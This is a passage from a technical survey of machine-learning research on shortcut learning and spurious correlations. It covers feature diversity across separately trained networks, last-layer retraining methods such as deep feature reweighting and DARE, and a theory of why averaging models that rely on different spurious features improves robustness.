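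Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the spurious feature to dominate early in training despite such exceptions:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here α is the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The factor 2α − 1 is that fraction minus the fraction in which it disagrees, since the two groups push the spurious feature's weight in opposite directions. The strengths of the spurious and core features are βˢ and βᶜ, where the core feature is the one that should determine the label.

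Suppose the background is twice as strong as the bird, so βˢ = 2 and βᶜ = 1. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, which makes the left side 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. This is greater than 1, so the background dominates at first. If α were 0.7, the left side would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the condition would fail. With these strengths, the condition holds only when α is above 0.75.

When the condition holds, the expected margin early in training is positive for examples that follow the shortcut and negative for the exceptions. The model therefore does worse on the exceptions than an untrained model before it can improve. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds results, where worst-group accuracy was very low after one pass through the data and rose with further training. But the theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length and assumes the neural tangent kernel regime. It also leaves the two strengths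 unknown, so nobody can check the condition directly on a real dataset.

The optimiser may affect what happens after that period. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that a network trained on Coloured MNIST learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Computing each update from a smaller batch of examples reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. The paper's theory, which assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for shortcut and core features, predicts that updates computed from the whole training set lead to shortcuts and that small random batches lead to core features. However, small batches do not always prevent shortcuts, since the 180 settings that Shah and colleagues tried included batches of only four examples.

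### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression: the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. For N training examples, the expected length in bits is, up to a term that is the same for every model,

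L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the cost of describing model p and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p needs compared with the true probabilities. A simple model has a low L and a complex but more accurate model has a low D. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with N, so the complex model becomes the better choice when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

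Suppose colour predicts the label 90% of the time and shape 98% of the time, and a model that uses shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one that uses colour. Encoding a label takes 0.469 bits on average with colour and 0.141 bits with shape, so shape gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 3,050 examples. If colour were right 97% of the time, it would take about 18,900 examples. If both features were always right, as in MNIST-CIFAR, shape would save no bits per label, and colour would give the shorter description however much data there was.

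More data can also do harm. Suppose each image has a watermark showing which environment it came from. A model that uses both shape and watermark predicts every training label, but takes another 5,000 bits to describe. Above about 35,400 examples, the shortest description includes the watermark, and the model becomes unreliable in environments with unfamiliar watermarks. Between the two thresholds, the shortest description uses only shape.

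Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on a version of Coloured MNIST with watermarks. They measured a feature's description length by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and adding up the excess loss before the networks converged. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network can learn from few examples. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes with the competing features present, and recorded the size at which the networks switched from one main feature to another. As predicted, networks stopped relying on colour at smaller dataset sizes when colour was noisier, and they needed more data to start relying on watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

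This is strong evidence that the theory captures feature choice on this task, though its predictions depend on costs that were themselves measured with neural networks. Each of its candidate models uses a separate set of features, so the theory predicts abrupt switches, whereas real networks change gradually and use a mixture for a while. Natural images contain many partly predictive features, and the experiments do not show how well the theory would work on them.

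The theory also suggests that pretraining could help. If a network has already learned about shapes from other data, describing a model that uses them takes fewer additional bits, so the network should stop relying on the colour shortcut after fewer examples. This is consistent with the partial success Shah and colleagues had when they started from networks that already used the complex features.

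## What a single training run leaves out

Pretraining can help with a later task only if the network computes the features the task needs. Zhang and Bottou argue that a single training run usually leaves some of them out, even when the network could have learned them. Their main evidence is that several copies of a network, trained the same way on the same data, together contain features that one much larger network lacks. In this section, feature diversity means the number of features a model computes.

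### When two representations are equivalent

The argument needs a definition of what it means for one representation to contain something that another lacks. Zhang and Bottou judge a representation Φ by the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach with it on a distribution P:

C(Φ) = min over w of E[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)]

Here E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from P. Joining two representations into Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂ can never raise C, because the classifier can give the extra features zero weight. If adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ lowers C, then Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks. If C(Φ₁) = C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C(Φ₂), the two carry equivalent information. "Information" here means only what a linear classifier can use.

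Two representations can have the same loss without being equivalent. Two features that each predict 75% of labels correctly give the same logistic loss when used alone, but if their errors are independent, a classifier that uses both has a lower loss.

Training a network twice would be pointless in an idealised setting where both runs find the best possible representation, with no limit on the number or kind of features. The two representations must carry equivalent information. Joining them leaves the loss unchanged, because each already has the lowest loss that any representation can reach. For a convex loss function, averaging the outputs of the two best classifiers doesn't help either.

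However, the proof compares losses on P only, and the equivalence can disappear on another distribution. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the loss is the squared error, and two features φ₁ and φ₂ both equal y in every training example. Either feature alone gives zero loss, so they are equivalent. In a new environment, φ₁ still equals y but φ₂ is the result of a coin toss. The best classifier using only φ₁ still has a loss of 0, while the best one using only φ₂ has a loss of 1. Since nobody knows in advance which feature will keep working, Zhang and Bottou recommend keeping them all.

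The full benefit of keeping both features depends on refitting the classifier in the new environment. In training, any two weights that add to 1 give zero loss. If the classifier stays fixed, its loss in the new environment is 2w₂², where w₂ is the weight on φ₂. The loss is 0 if the classifier relied on φ₁ alone, 0.5 if it relied equally on both, and 2 if it relied on φ₂ alone. A refitted classifier can reach zero loss as long as the representation contains φ₁.

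### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

To test this on photographs, Zhang and Bottou trained up to ten ResNet50s on ImageNet, deliberately changing only the random seed, which affects things like the initial weights and the order of the training images. They then froze the networks, concatenated their features, and trained linear probes on three other datasets. The hardest was iNaturalist 2018, which contains wildlife photographs labelled by species.

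| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5M | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% | 90.57% |
| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375M | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% | 92.13% |
| Four ResNet50s, trained jointly as one network | 94M | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% | 90.61% |
| Four ResNet50s, trained separately | 94M | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% | 93.09% |
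| Ten ResNet50s, trained separately | 235M | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% | 93.75% |

The ten small networks and the wide one were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the ten were 11 percentage points better on iNaturalist, with fewer parameters. The number of features does not explain the difference, because four ResNet50s give the probe as many features as one network four times as wide and were still about 8 points better on iNaturalist.

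Going from one network to ten raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points, so separate runs are only roughly equivalent on the training distribution. The gains on other datasets were larger, even as a share of the original errors. Using ten networks instead of one removed 11% of the errors on ImageNet, 19% on iNaturalist, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 34% on CIFAR-10. Going from four networks to ten added only 0.2 points on ImageNet but 3.1 on iNaturalist.

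A deeper network showed the same pattern. Ten ResNet152s reached 52.7% on iNaturalist, compared with 39.7% for one. But the advantage was much smaller for networks trained without labels. With SwAV, a method that trains a network to produce related features for altered versions of the same image, five ResNet50s with 118 million parameters in total reached 49.1% on iNaturalist, while a single wider network with 94 million reached 47.6%. Four ResNet50s trained with labels had beaten a single network of the same size by 9 points. Training to predict labels may therefore partly explain why so many useful features were missing.

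### Why one run does not collect them all

The jointly trained network in the table has the same architecture as the four separate ResNet50s, with four branches that feed one classifier. Zhang and Bottou tested each branch by fitting a linear classifier to its features alone. One branch reached 74.33% accuracy on the ImageNet training images, and the other three reached 9.25%, 0.96% and 0.40%, so the network relied almost entirely on one branch.

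This looks like gradient starvation, although the experiment does not isolate the cause. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) had described a similar "feature competition" in images made of two handwritten digits, where learning good features from one digit made it harder to learn good features from the other.

On ImageNet itself, joint training also did 2.5 points worse than separate training. The equivalence theorem cannot explain this gap, because it assumes that training finds the best representation for the training distribution, and joint training evidently did not find it.

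According to Zhang and Bottou, training tends to keep a feature only if it lowers the loss given everything else the network already computes. Weight decay makes this worse by shrinking features that look redundant. They trained a ResNet18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, then fitted a linear probe on its features to classify CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they pretrained on CIFAR-100 and transferred to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered the transfer accuracy by only 3 points, from 78.9% to 75.9%. A network that has to distinguish a hundred classes may need to keep more features than one that distinguishes ten. The paper gives the weight decay strength as 0.0005 in its table of results and 0.00004 in its appendix, so it is unclear which value produced these drops.

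Zhang and Bottou infer from another experiment that a training run learns some features and later loses them. They trained a ResNet18 on photographs of birds with a high learning rate, saved it at five points during the run, and concatenated the features of the five snapshots. They then tested how well these features could tell apart five new species, given one labelled photograph of each. The best single snapshot scored 59.7% and the five together scored 72.6%. Noise could also explain the gain, since a high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating and combining snapshots would average out some of the fluctuation. The best snapshot did worse than a ResNet18 trained in the usual way, which scored 63.4%.

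Network size does not seem to be the obstacle. Zhang and Bottou also trained one ResNet18 to reproduce the outputs of five separately trained ones, a technique called distillation. It scored 71.0% on the same test, above both the ordinary ResNet18 and the concatenation of the five (67.0%). A small network can therefore hold a richer representation if its training target requires one. But a ResNet50 distilled from five others did no better than an ordinary ResNet50 after fine-tuning on iNaturalist, with both reaching 64.2%.

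Fine-tuning, which continues to train all of a network's weights on the new task, can also undo the benefit of concatenation. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned ten concatenated ResNet50s in a single run, they got 64.39% accuracy on iNaturalist, compared with 64.19% for one network. They got 69.07% when they fine-tuned each network separately, froze all ten, and trained a final classifier on the combined features. Averaging the outputs of separately fine-tuned networks worked almost as well.

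After fine-tuning, however, the network four times as wide reached 66.99%, so the ten networks' lead shrank from 11 points to 2. With enough labelled data from the new task, fine-tuning can probably add many of the features that pretraining left out. A poor representation lowers accuracy most when the features cannot be changed.

### Matching the training compute

Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) tested whether several networks are still better when total training is about the same. They trained one ResNet50 on ImageNet for 450,000 steps, and sets of two, four or five that each split 400,000 steps equally among their networks. They then fitted linear probes as before.

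| Networks | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Five briefly trained networks scored 12.5 points higher than the single one on iNaturalist and only 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. The extra features therefore required no extra training, but they did require a larger model, since five networks need about five times as much compute to run as one and give the probe five times as many features.

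The experiment also lacks a single network trained for 80,000 steps as a control. Long training may remove features that would have transferred. If a single short run transferred better than a long one, some of the gain would come from stopping early rather than from combining networks. The network trained for 450,000 steps was more accurate on ImageNet than the single ResNet50 in the 2023 experiments (78.4% against 75.6%) but less accurate on iNaturalist (33.7% against 37.9%). The two papers used different optimisers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

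Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes the single network in this comparison as larger, but it was a ResNet50 of the same width as the others. Yang and colleagues did not compare one wide network with several narrow ones at equal compute, which would be informative. Some recent work does make such comparisons, but only for accuracy on the training distribution, not under distribution shift. In the theoretical model of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one network works better at low compute budgets and an ensemble works better at high ones. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) finds that training two or more networks is better than training one only above a certain compute budget, which grows almost with the square of the amount of data. *Pre-training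 under infinite compute* (2025) reports that an ensemble can outperform one larger model with the same total number of parameters.

Yang and colleagues also argue that broader training data would not solve the problem on its own. In their example, a network can compute only two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when φ₁ is above 0.5" classifies the other three correctly, so φ₂ is unnecessary.

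One task in the training mixture has half of its examples at (0, 1) and a quarter at each of the positive points. A classifier that uses φ₂ can solve it perfectly. A linear probe on φ₁ alone cannot exceed 75% accuracy, however many labelled examples it has, because the negative examples lie between the two positive groups along φ₁. Training on the mixture has therefore lost a feature needed for one of the tasks in it.

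The example depends on allowing only those two features. A network that could also compute the absolute value of φ₁ would classify all four points correctly. The example therefore proves that broad training data can leave out a needed feature, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

### When nobody retrains the classifier

The linear-probe experiments involved training a new classifier on labelled examples from the new task. The results show that the extra features were available, but not that a model trained on one distribution would do better on another without further training. The experimenters could not have tested a fixed model on iNaturalist, because its species labels differ from ImageNet's classes. Deploying a classifier in a new hospital without any labels from that hospital is a harder problem.

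Zhang and Bottou's experiment on Camelyon17 is closer to this situation. They trained DenseNet121 networks, another standard image architecture, on tissue images from three hospitals. They then froze the networks, concatenated their features, and trained a linear classifier on these features using images from the same hospitals. Finally, they tested the classifier on images from a new hospital. The results below use settings chosen with data from only the training hospitals, and show standard deviations over five repeats.

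| Networks | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6% ± 9.8 |
| 2 | 74.3% ± 8.0 |
| 5 | 75.0% ± 2.7 |
| 20 | 76.5% ± 0.5 |

Average accuracy rose by about 10 points from one network to twenty. The size of the gain is uncertain because, with only five repeats, the average for a single network has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The fall in the standard deviation is more striking, since a single network might score anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, depending on its random seed, while the twenty together scored almost the same every time.

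Even so, 76.5% is far below the 93% that Koh and colleagues measured for ordinary training on held-out patches from the training hospitals. For the twenty networks, training the final classifier with V-REx instead of ERM made almost no difference, giving 76.4%. Bonsai, a method that searches for further features, did slightly better, at 78.2%. The experiment does not identify which features the additional networks contributed. They may have added information about the shape of cells, or combining the networks may simply have averaged out errors that varied between runs.

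In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) used four image collections, each divided into four domains, such as sketches and photographs of the same kinds of object. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on three domains, chose the settings using only those three, and tested it on the fourth without further training. Averaged over the four collections, plain fine-tuning of a ResNet50 scored 72.0%, and two kinds of ensemble scored 72.5% and 72.9%.

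These gains of less than one point are much smaller than the 12 points that ten networks gained on iNaturalist. But the members of these ensembles all began from the same pretrained network, so they probably shared most of their features. The result does not show how well ten separately pretrained networks would have done.

Zhang and Bottou raised the average to 74.0% with a different method, dropout, which randomly switched off 90% of the features in the network's last representation at each step of fine-tuning. Normally a feature has little effect on the loss if other features supply the same information. When only a tenth of the features are active, many of those others are missing, so an otherwise redundant feature becomes useful. Training therefore favours relying on many features at once. Adding an ensemble raised the average only slightly, to 74.6%. Dropout helped less with a large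 vision transformer, raising the average from 70.5% to 71.4%.

Such heavy dropout works only if the network already computes useful features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet50 from scratch on one of the collections, the best dropout rate was close to zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy. They also tried a ResNet50 pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs with less varied alterations. Dropout raised its average only from 70.0% to 70.6%, below the 72.0% that the other pretrained network reached with plain fine-tuning. Zhang and Bottou attribute the difference to a richer representation in the network pretrained on more varied images. They did not measure richness separately, so the more varied alterations may have helped in some other way.

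## Whether ordinary training already learns enough features

Several researchers have argued that ordinary training already puts the necessary features into the representation, and that models fail out of distribution mainly because the last layer gives those features too little weight. If so, models need to use a broader set of the features they already compute. The remedy would be to retrain the last layer, which takes little time.

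Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training three ResNet-50s with ERM on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the type of bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to about 94% for all three networks. The networks could recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often outweighed the bird. A network's output on a full image was close to the sum of its outputs on the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests that the last layer was adding up two largely separate sets of features.

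### Retraining the last layer

If the features are present, a new last layer trained on data without the spurious correlation should make use of them. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original data, including the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Take held-out images and subsample them so that every group, meaning every combination of label and spurious attribute, has as many images as the smallest group.
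4. Compute the frozen network's features for these images, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Train a logistic regression on the features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero.
6. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The penalty matters because the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images, while the network computes 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

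The table compares the procedure with ERM and Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| ERM with retrained last layer | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
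| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Changing only the last layer roughly matched Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the averages are weighted by the training proportions, under which the spurious feature helps.

The features worked even when the network had never seen an exception to the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the first stage of training, which lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 89.9% and 89.0%. However, the retraining images should be new to the network. When they had already been used to train the features, CelebA accuracy reached only 80.7%, probably because a network's features for images it has trained on differ from its features for new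 ones.

### How much comes from pretraining

These networks all started from ImageNet weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which is much larger, the same experiment gave 85.0%. The CelebA result is therefore better evidence that ERM itself learns the needed features.

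Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied what determines feature quality, measured by worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer. The training method made little difference. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% and ERM 68.8% before retraining, but afterwards they scored 90.0% and 91.1%. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. On most datasets, retraining did not improve the best Group DRO models, so Group DRO's advantage seems to lie mainly in its last layer.

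Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, and 92.9% when its features were also trained on Waterbirds. The figures were 94.0% and 94.3% for a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a bigger dataset that includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of feature learning. High accuracy on it may show only that a network learned about birds in pretraining.

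Their results on weight decay support part of Zhang and Bottou's argument. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. Weight decay had apparently improved the last layer without improving the features under it. On a set of satellite images, however, some weight decay gave better features.

### Finding a classifier for a new domain

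In CelebA and Waterbirds, every group in the test data also appears in the training data, even if rarely. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether ERM's features would also be good enough for an entirely new domain. They used DomainBed, a collection of image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings and sketches.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on all but one of a dataset's domains and froze its features. They then "cheated" by training the last layer on labelled images from every domain, including the held-out one, though not on the test images. This scored roughly 10 to 15 points higher than the best existing methods and usually about as well as training the whole network on every domain. The pretrained network's features did not give the same result without fine-tuning, so ERM had contributed something beyond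 pretraining.

The experiment shows that a good last layer exists, but finding it took labelled data from the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed a method that does without such data, domain-adjusted regression (DARE). For each training domain e, they compute the mean μₑ and covariance Σₑ of the frozen features, and multiply the features by Σₑ^(−1/2), which makes them uncorrelated with variance 1. They then train one linear classifier β on all the domains, under a constraint:

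softmax(βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) μₑ) = 1/k for every class

Here k is the number of classes. The classifier must favour no class at a domain's average features, so a shift in the average should barely affect its predictions. A new domain's covariance is unknown, so DARE uses the average adjustment from the training domains.

Averaged over each dataset's domains, DARE beat an ERM last layer trained on the same frozen features by about 3 points on Office-Home, 2 on DomainNet and 1 on PACS, but did no better on VLCS. These gains are much smaller than those from cheating. Features can therefore be sufficient for a new domain even when the training data are not enough to determine how to weight them.

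IRM also did better with frozen features. It beat ERM on five of DomainNet's six domains, whereas in earlier experiments that trained whole networks it had scored 5 to 10 points below ERM on some of them. One possible reason is that IRMv1 training does not learn new features, which Chen and colleagues proved for a two-layer network. If an OOD objective can only reweight features, it depends on ERM having learned them first.

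### Many copies of simple features

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, propose that a last layer can neglect useful features because networks compute simple features many times and complex ones only a few times. They trained a small network to distinguish coloured images of the digits 1 and 5, and counted a feature as a colour or shape feature if its correlation with that property was above 90%. Of the 32 features in the last representation, 26 were colour features and 4 were shape features, although shape predicted the label better.

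A classifier can rely more on a feature when the representation contains more copies of it. Let x₁ and x₂ each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the representation contains d copies of x₁ and one of x₂. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. That classifier gives each of the d + 1 features the weight 2/(d + 1). Using all the copies keeps the sum small, because dividing a weight W equally among d of them reduces its contribution from W² to W²/d.

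With nine copies of x₁, x₁ has a total weight of 1.8 and x₂ has 0.2. Gradient starvation produces the same 9 to 1 split when one feature is three times as strong as another. If x₁ reverses in a new environment, x₂ is again too weak to correct the prediction.

In practice, last layers may never reach the maximum-margin solution. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retrained last layers were still some way from it after ten times the usual number of steps. But copying x₁ increases its influence even if the last layer never reaches that solution. If all the weights start at zero, the weights on x₂ and on each copy of x₁ grow at the same average rate, so nine copies together have nine times the influence of x₂ from the first step.

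To counter this, Addepalli and colleagues add a penalty for outputs from which the features cannot be reconstructed:

‖Φ(x) − T(WᵀΦ(x))‖

W holds the last layer's weights, WᵀΦ(x) is the model's output, and T is a second function, trained at the same time to reconstruct the features from that output. An output that depended only on colour would give T no information about shape. One version of the penalty counts only the largest error on any single feature, so the penalty for failing to reconstruct 26 copies is no larger than for failing to reconstruct one. Addepalli and colleagues proved that, in the example above, minimising this penalty gives the copies the same total weight as x₂.

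The method first trains the network with ERM, then freezes the features and retrains the last layer with the penalty. Next it freezes the last layer and fine-tunes the features, again with the penalty. If both parts could change at once, the network might satisfy the penalty by computing only copies of one simple feature.

The main test used a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR and a model with separate subnetworks for the digit and the photograph. At test time, the experimenters replaced the digit's features with their average over all digits, so only the photograph's features could be used to identify the class.

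| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| ERM | 51.9% |
| ERM, then last layer retrained without the penalty | 52.7% |
| ERM, then last layer retrained with the penalty | 59.1% |
| The same, then features fine-tuned with the penalty | 68.1% |
| ERM, then last layer retrained on images with random digits | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained on images with random digits | 88.5% |

The penalty recovered about half of the gain available from a better last layer, without using any data in which the digit was uninformative. But the last two rows also limit the claim that ERM learns enough features. Retraining only ERM's last layer on the random-digit data recovered 13.2 of the 36.6 points between ERM and the network trained on that data, and the other 23.4 points required better features.

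The penalty also helped on less artificial data. Average accuracy on DomainBed rose from 63.3% to 65.7% with the penalty on only the last layer, and to 66.8% with the fine-tuning step. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, where accuracy rose from 46.1% to 54.1%.

### Retraining without group labels

Deep feature reweighting requires someone to identify the spurious feature in advance and label enough images for it. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that methods that train without group labels often still use those labels on validation data to choose settings.

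Some earlier work had suggested that retraining might help even on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set, which one group of researchers called a "free lunch". But Hill and colleagues found that retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for each set, while keeping the amount of data constant. With the benchmarks' natural proportions, retraining did not clearly improve worst-group accuracy on any of the four datasets.

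Methods that don't use group labels can still balance the groups indirectly, for example by balancing the classes. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA and blond women about 14%, so giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises the share of blond men to about 3%. This cannot help when the classes are already balanced, as in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. On MultiNLI, ERM did better than every version of retraining that Hill and colleagues tried.

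Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) relies on the ERM model's mistakes instead. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), with a correction for class size, where p is the ERM model's probability for the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. If the ERM model relies on background, many of the heavily weighted images will be birds on the wrong background. Mislabelled images will also get high weights, and if the held-out data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, AFR has none to emphasise. Hill and colleagues expect such methods to do roughly no better than retraining on perfectly group-balanced data.

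### Features that retraining cannot recover

The quality of the frozen features may depend on how reliably the shortcut predicted the class in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on a five-class version of Coloured MNIST. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when colour had matched the class in 80% of the training images, 91.6% when it had matched in 95%, and 77.3% when it had matched in all of them. A network trained with no such correlation scored 94.5%.

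Ordinary training fails more clearly on the original two-class MNIST-CIFAR. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained last layer identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. But when the match was perfect, the retrained layer did about as well as one fitted to a network trained only on digits, and that layer reached 61.4%. The network had apparently learned very little about vehicles from the joined images.

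Theory does not settle how common this is. Chen and colleagues prove that ERM learns both invariant and spurious features in a simplified two-layer network, which learns the spurious feature faster if that feature predicts the label better in training. Their main theorem uses a linear activation function, which makes it easier for both features to keep growing. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) also analyses a two-layer network, but under its assumptions the core feature stays almost at its initial level while the spurious one grows rapidly.

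In large image classifiers, how much retraining only the last layer can achieve depends on the test. Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet images with altered textures to make a ResNet-50 rely more on shape. Retraining its last layer on these images raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. On ImageNet-R, however, the original network scored 23.8%, and retraining the last layer on both ordinary and altered images raised this only to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from training the whole network on both.

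Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, found a similar limit in small language models trained on artificial sequences. They inserted each "fact", a pair of tokens, into some of ten templates during training, then tested whether a model could complete the pair in a template where it had never appeared. Models that had seen each fact in very few templates often failed. Retraining only the output layer on more varied data did not restore their ability to generalise. Recall of the facts improved only when the researchers also changed the input embeddings.

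## Averaging models that use different unreliable features

Lin and colleagues argue that averaging several models works because the combined model relies on many spurious features and gives each of them little influence. Averaging isn't meant to remove spurious features and, unlike retraining the last layer, doesn't require data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. In this section, feature diversity means the number of features a combined model uses.

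The example has three classes. In the training photographs, dogs have black fur and stand on a floor, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

| Features used | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
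| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two models | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass misleads one model and the brown fur misleads the other, so both are wrong. Their average is right, because the evidence from shape adds up while the misleading evidence is split between two classes.

This could not happen with only two classes, because if both models score the wrong class above the right one, so does their average. Averaging also fails when the spurious features point to the same wrong class. For a brown dog on sand, both models would give (0.4, 0, 0.6), and so would the average.

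### A theory of how features break

Lin and colleagues generalise the example to any number of features. An invariant feature always points to the correct class. A spurious feature, such as the background, takes one of three values (floor, grass or sand), each typical of one class in training. In a new environment, the feature keeps its usual value for a given class with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it takes one of the three values at random, possibly the usual one. It therefore points to the correct class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3. With p = 0.9, these probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%.

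A model in this theory selects some of the features and adds them up. The theory assumes unlimited training data, very little noise, and features that do not overlap. Under these assumptions, each selected feature in effect counts as one vote for the class it indicates, so the calculation resembles the earlier majority vote, but with three classes instead of two.

Suppose each model has two invariant and three spurious features. The correct class always gets at least two votes. The model is wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, the vote is tied at two each. This has probability 6(p/3)³, and the model loses half of these ties. Its expected accuracy is therefore

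1 − 5p³/27

If the two models share no features, their average has four invariant and six spurious ones. Now a wrong class wins outright only if it gets at least five of the six spurious votes and the correct class gets none of them. Including ties, the expected accuracy is

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

With p = 0.9, this gives 86.5% for each model and 97.3% for the average. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6% and 97.4%.

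For larger numbers of features, they use an approximation. A model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features has accuracy F(t), where F is an increasing function that depends on p, and

t = ((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s

The numerator is the correct class's expected lead over a wrong class, and the denominator is proportional to the random variation in that lead. For the average of two models, which share m_s of their spurious features,

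t = ((1 − p)(n_s + n_s′) + n_v + n_v′) / √(n_s + n_s′ + 2m_s)

If the models have equal numbers of features and share no spurious ones, averaging doubles the expected lead but multiplies the variation by only √2. Sharing spurious features reduces the benefit, and if the models share all of them, t is the same as for one model.

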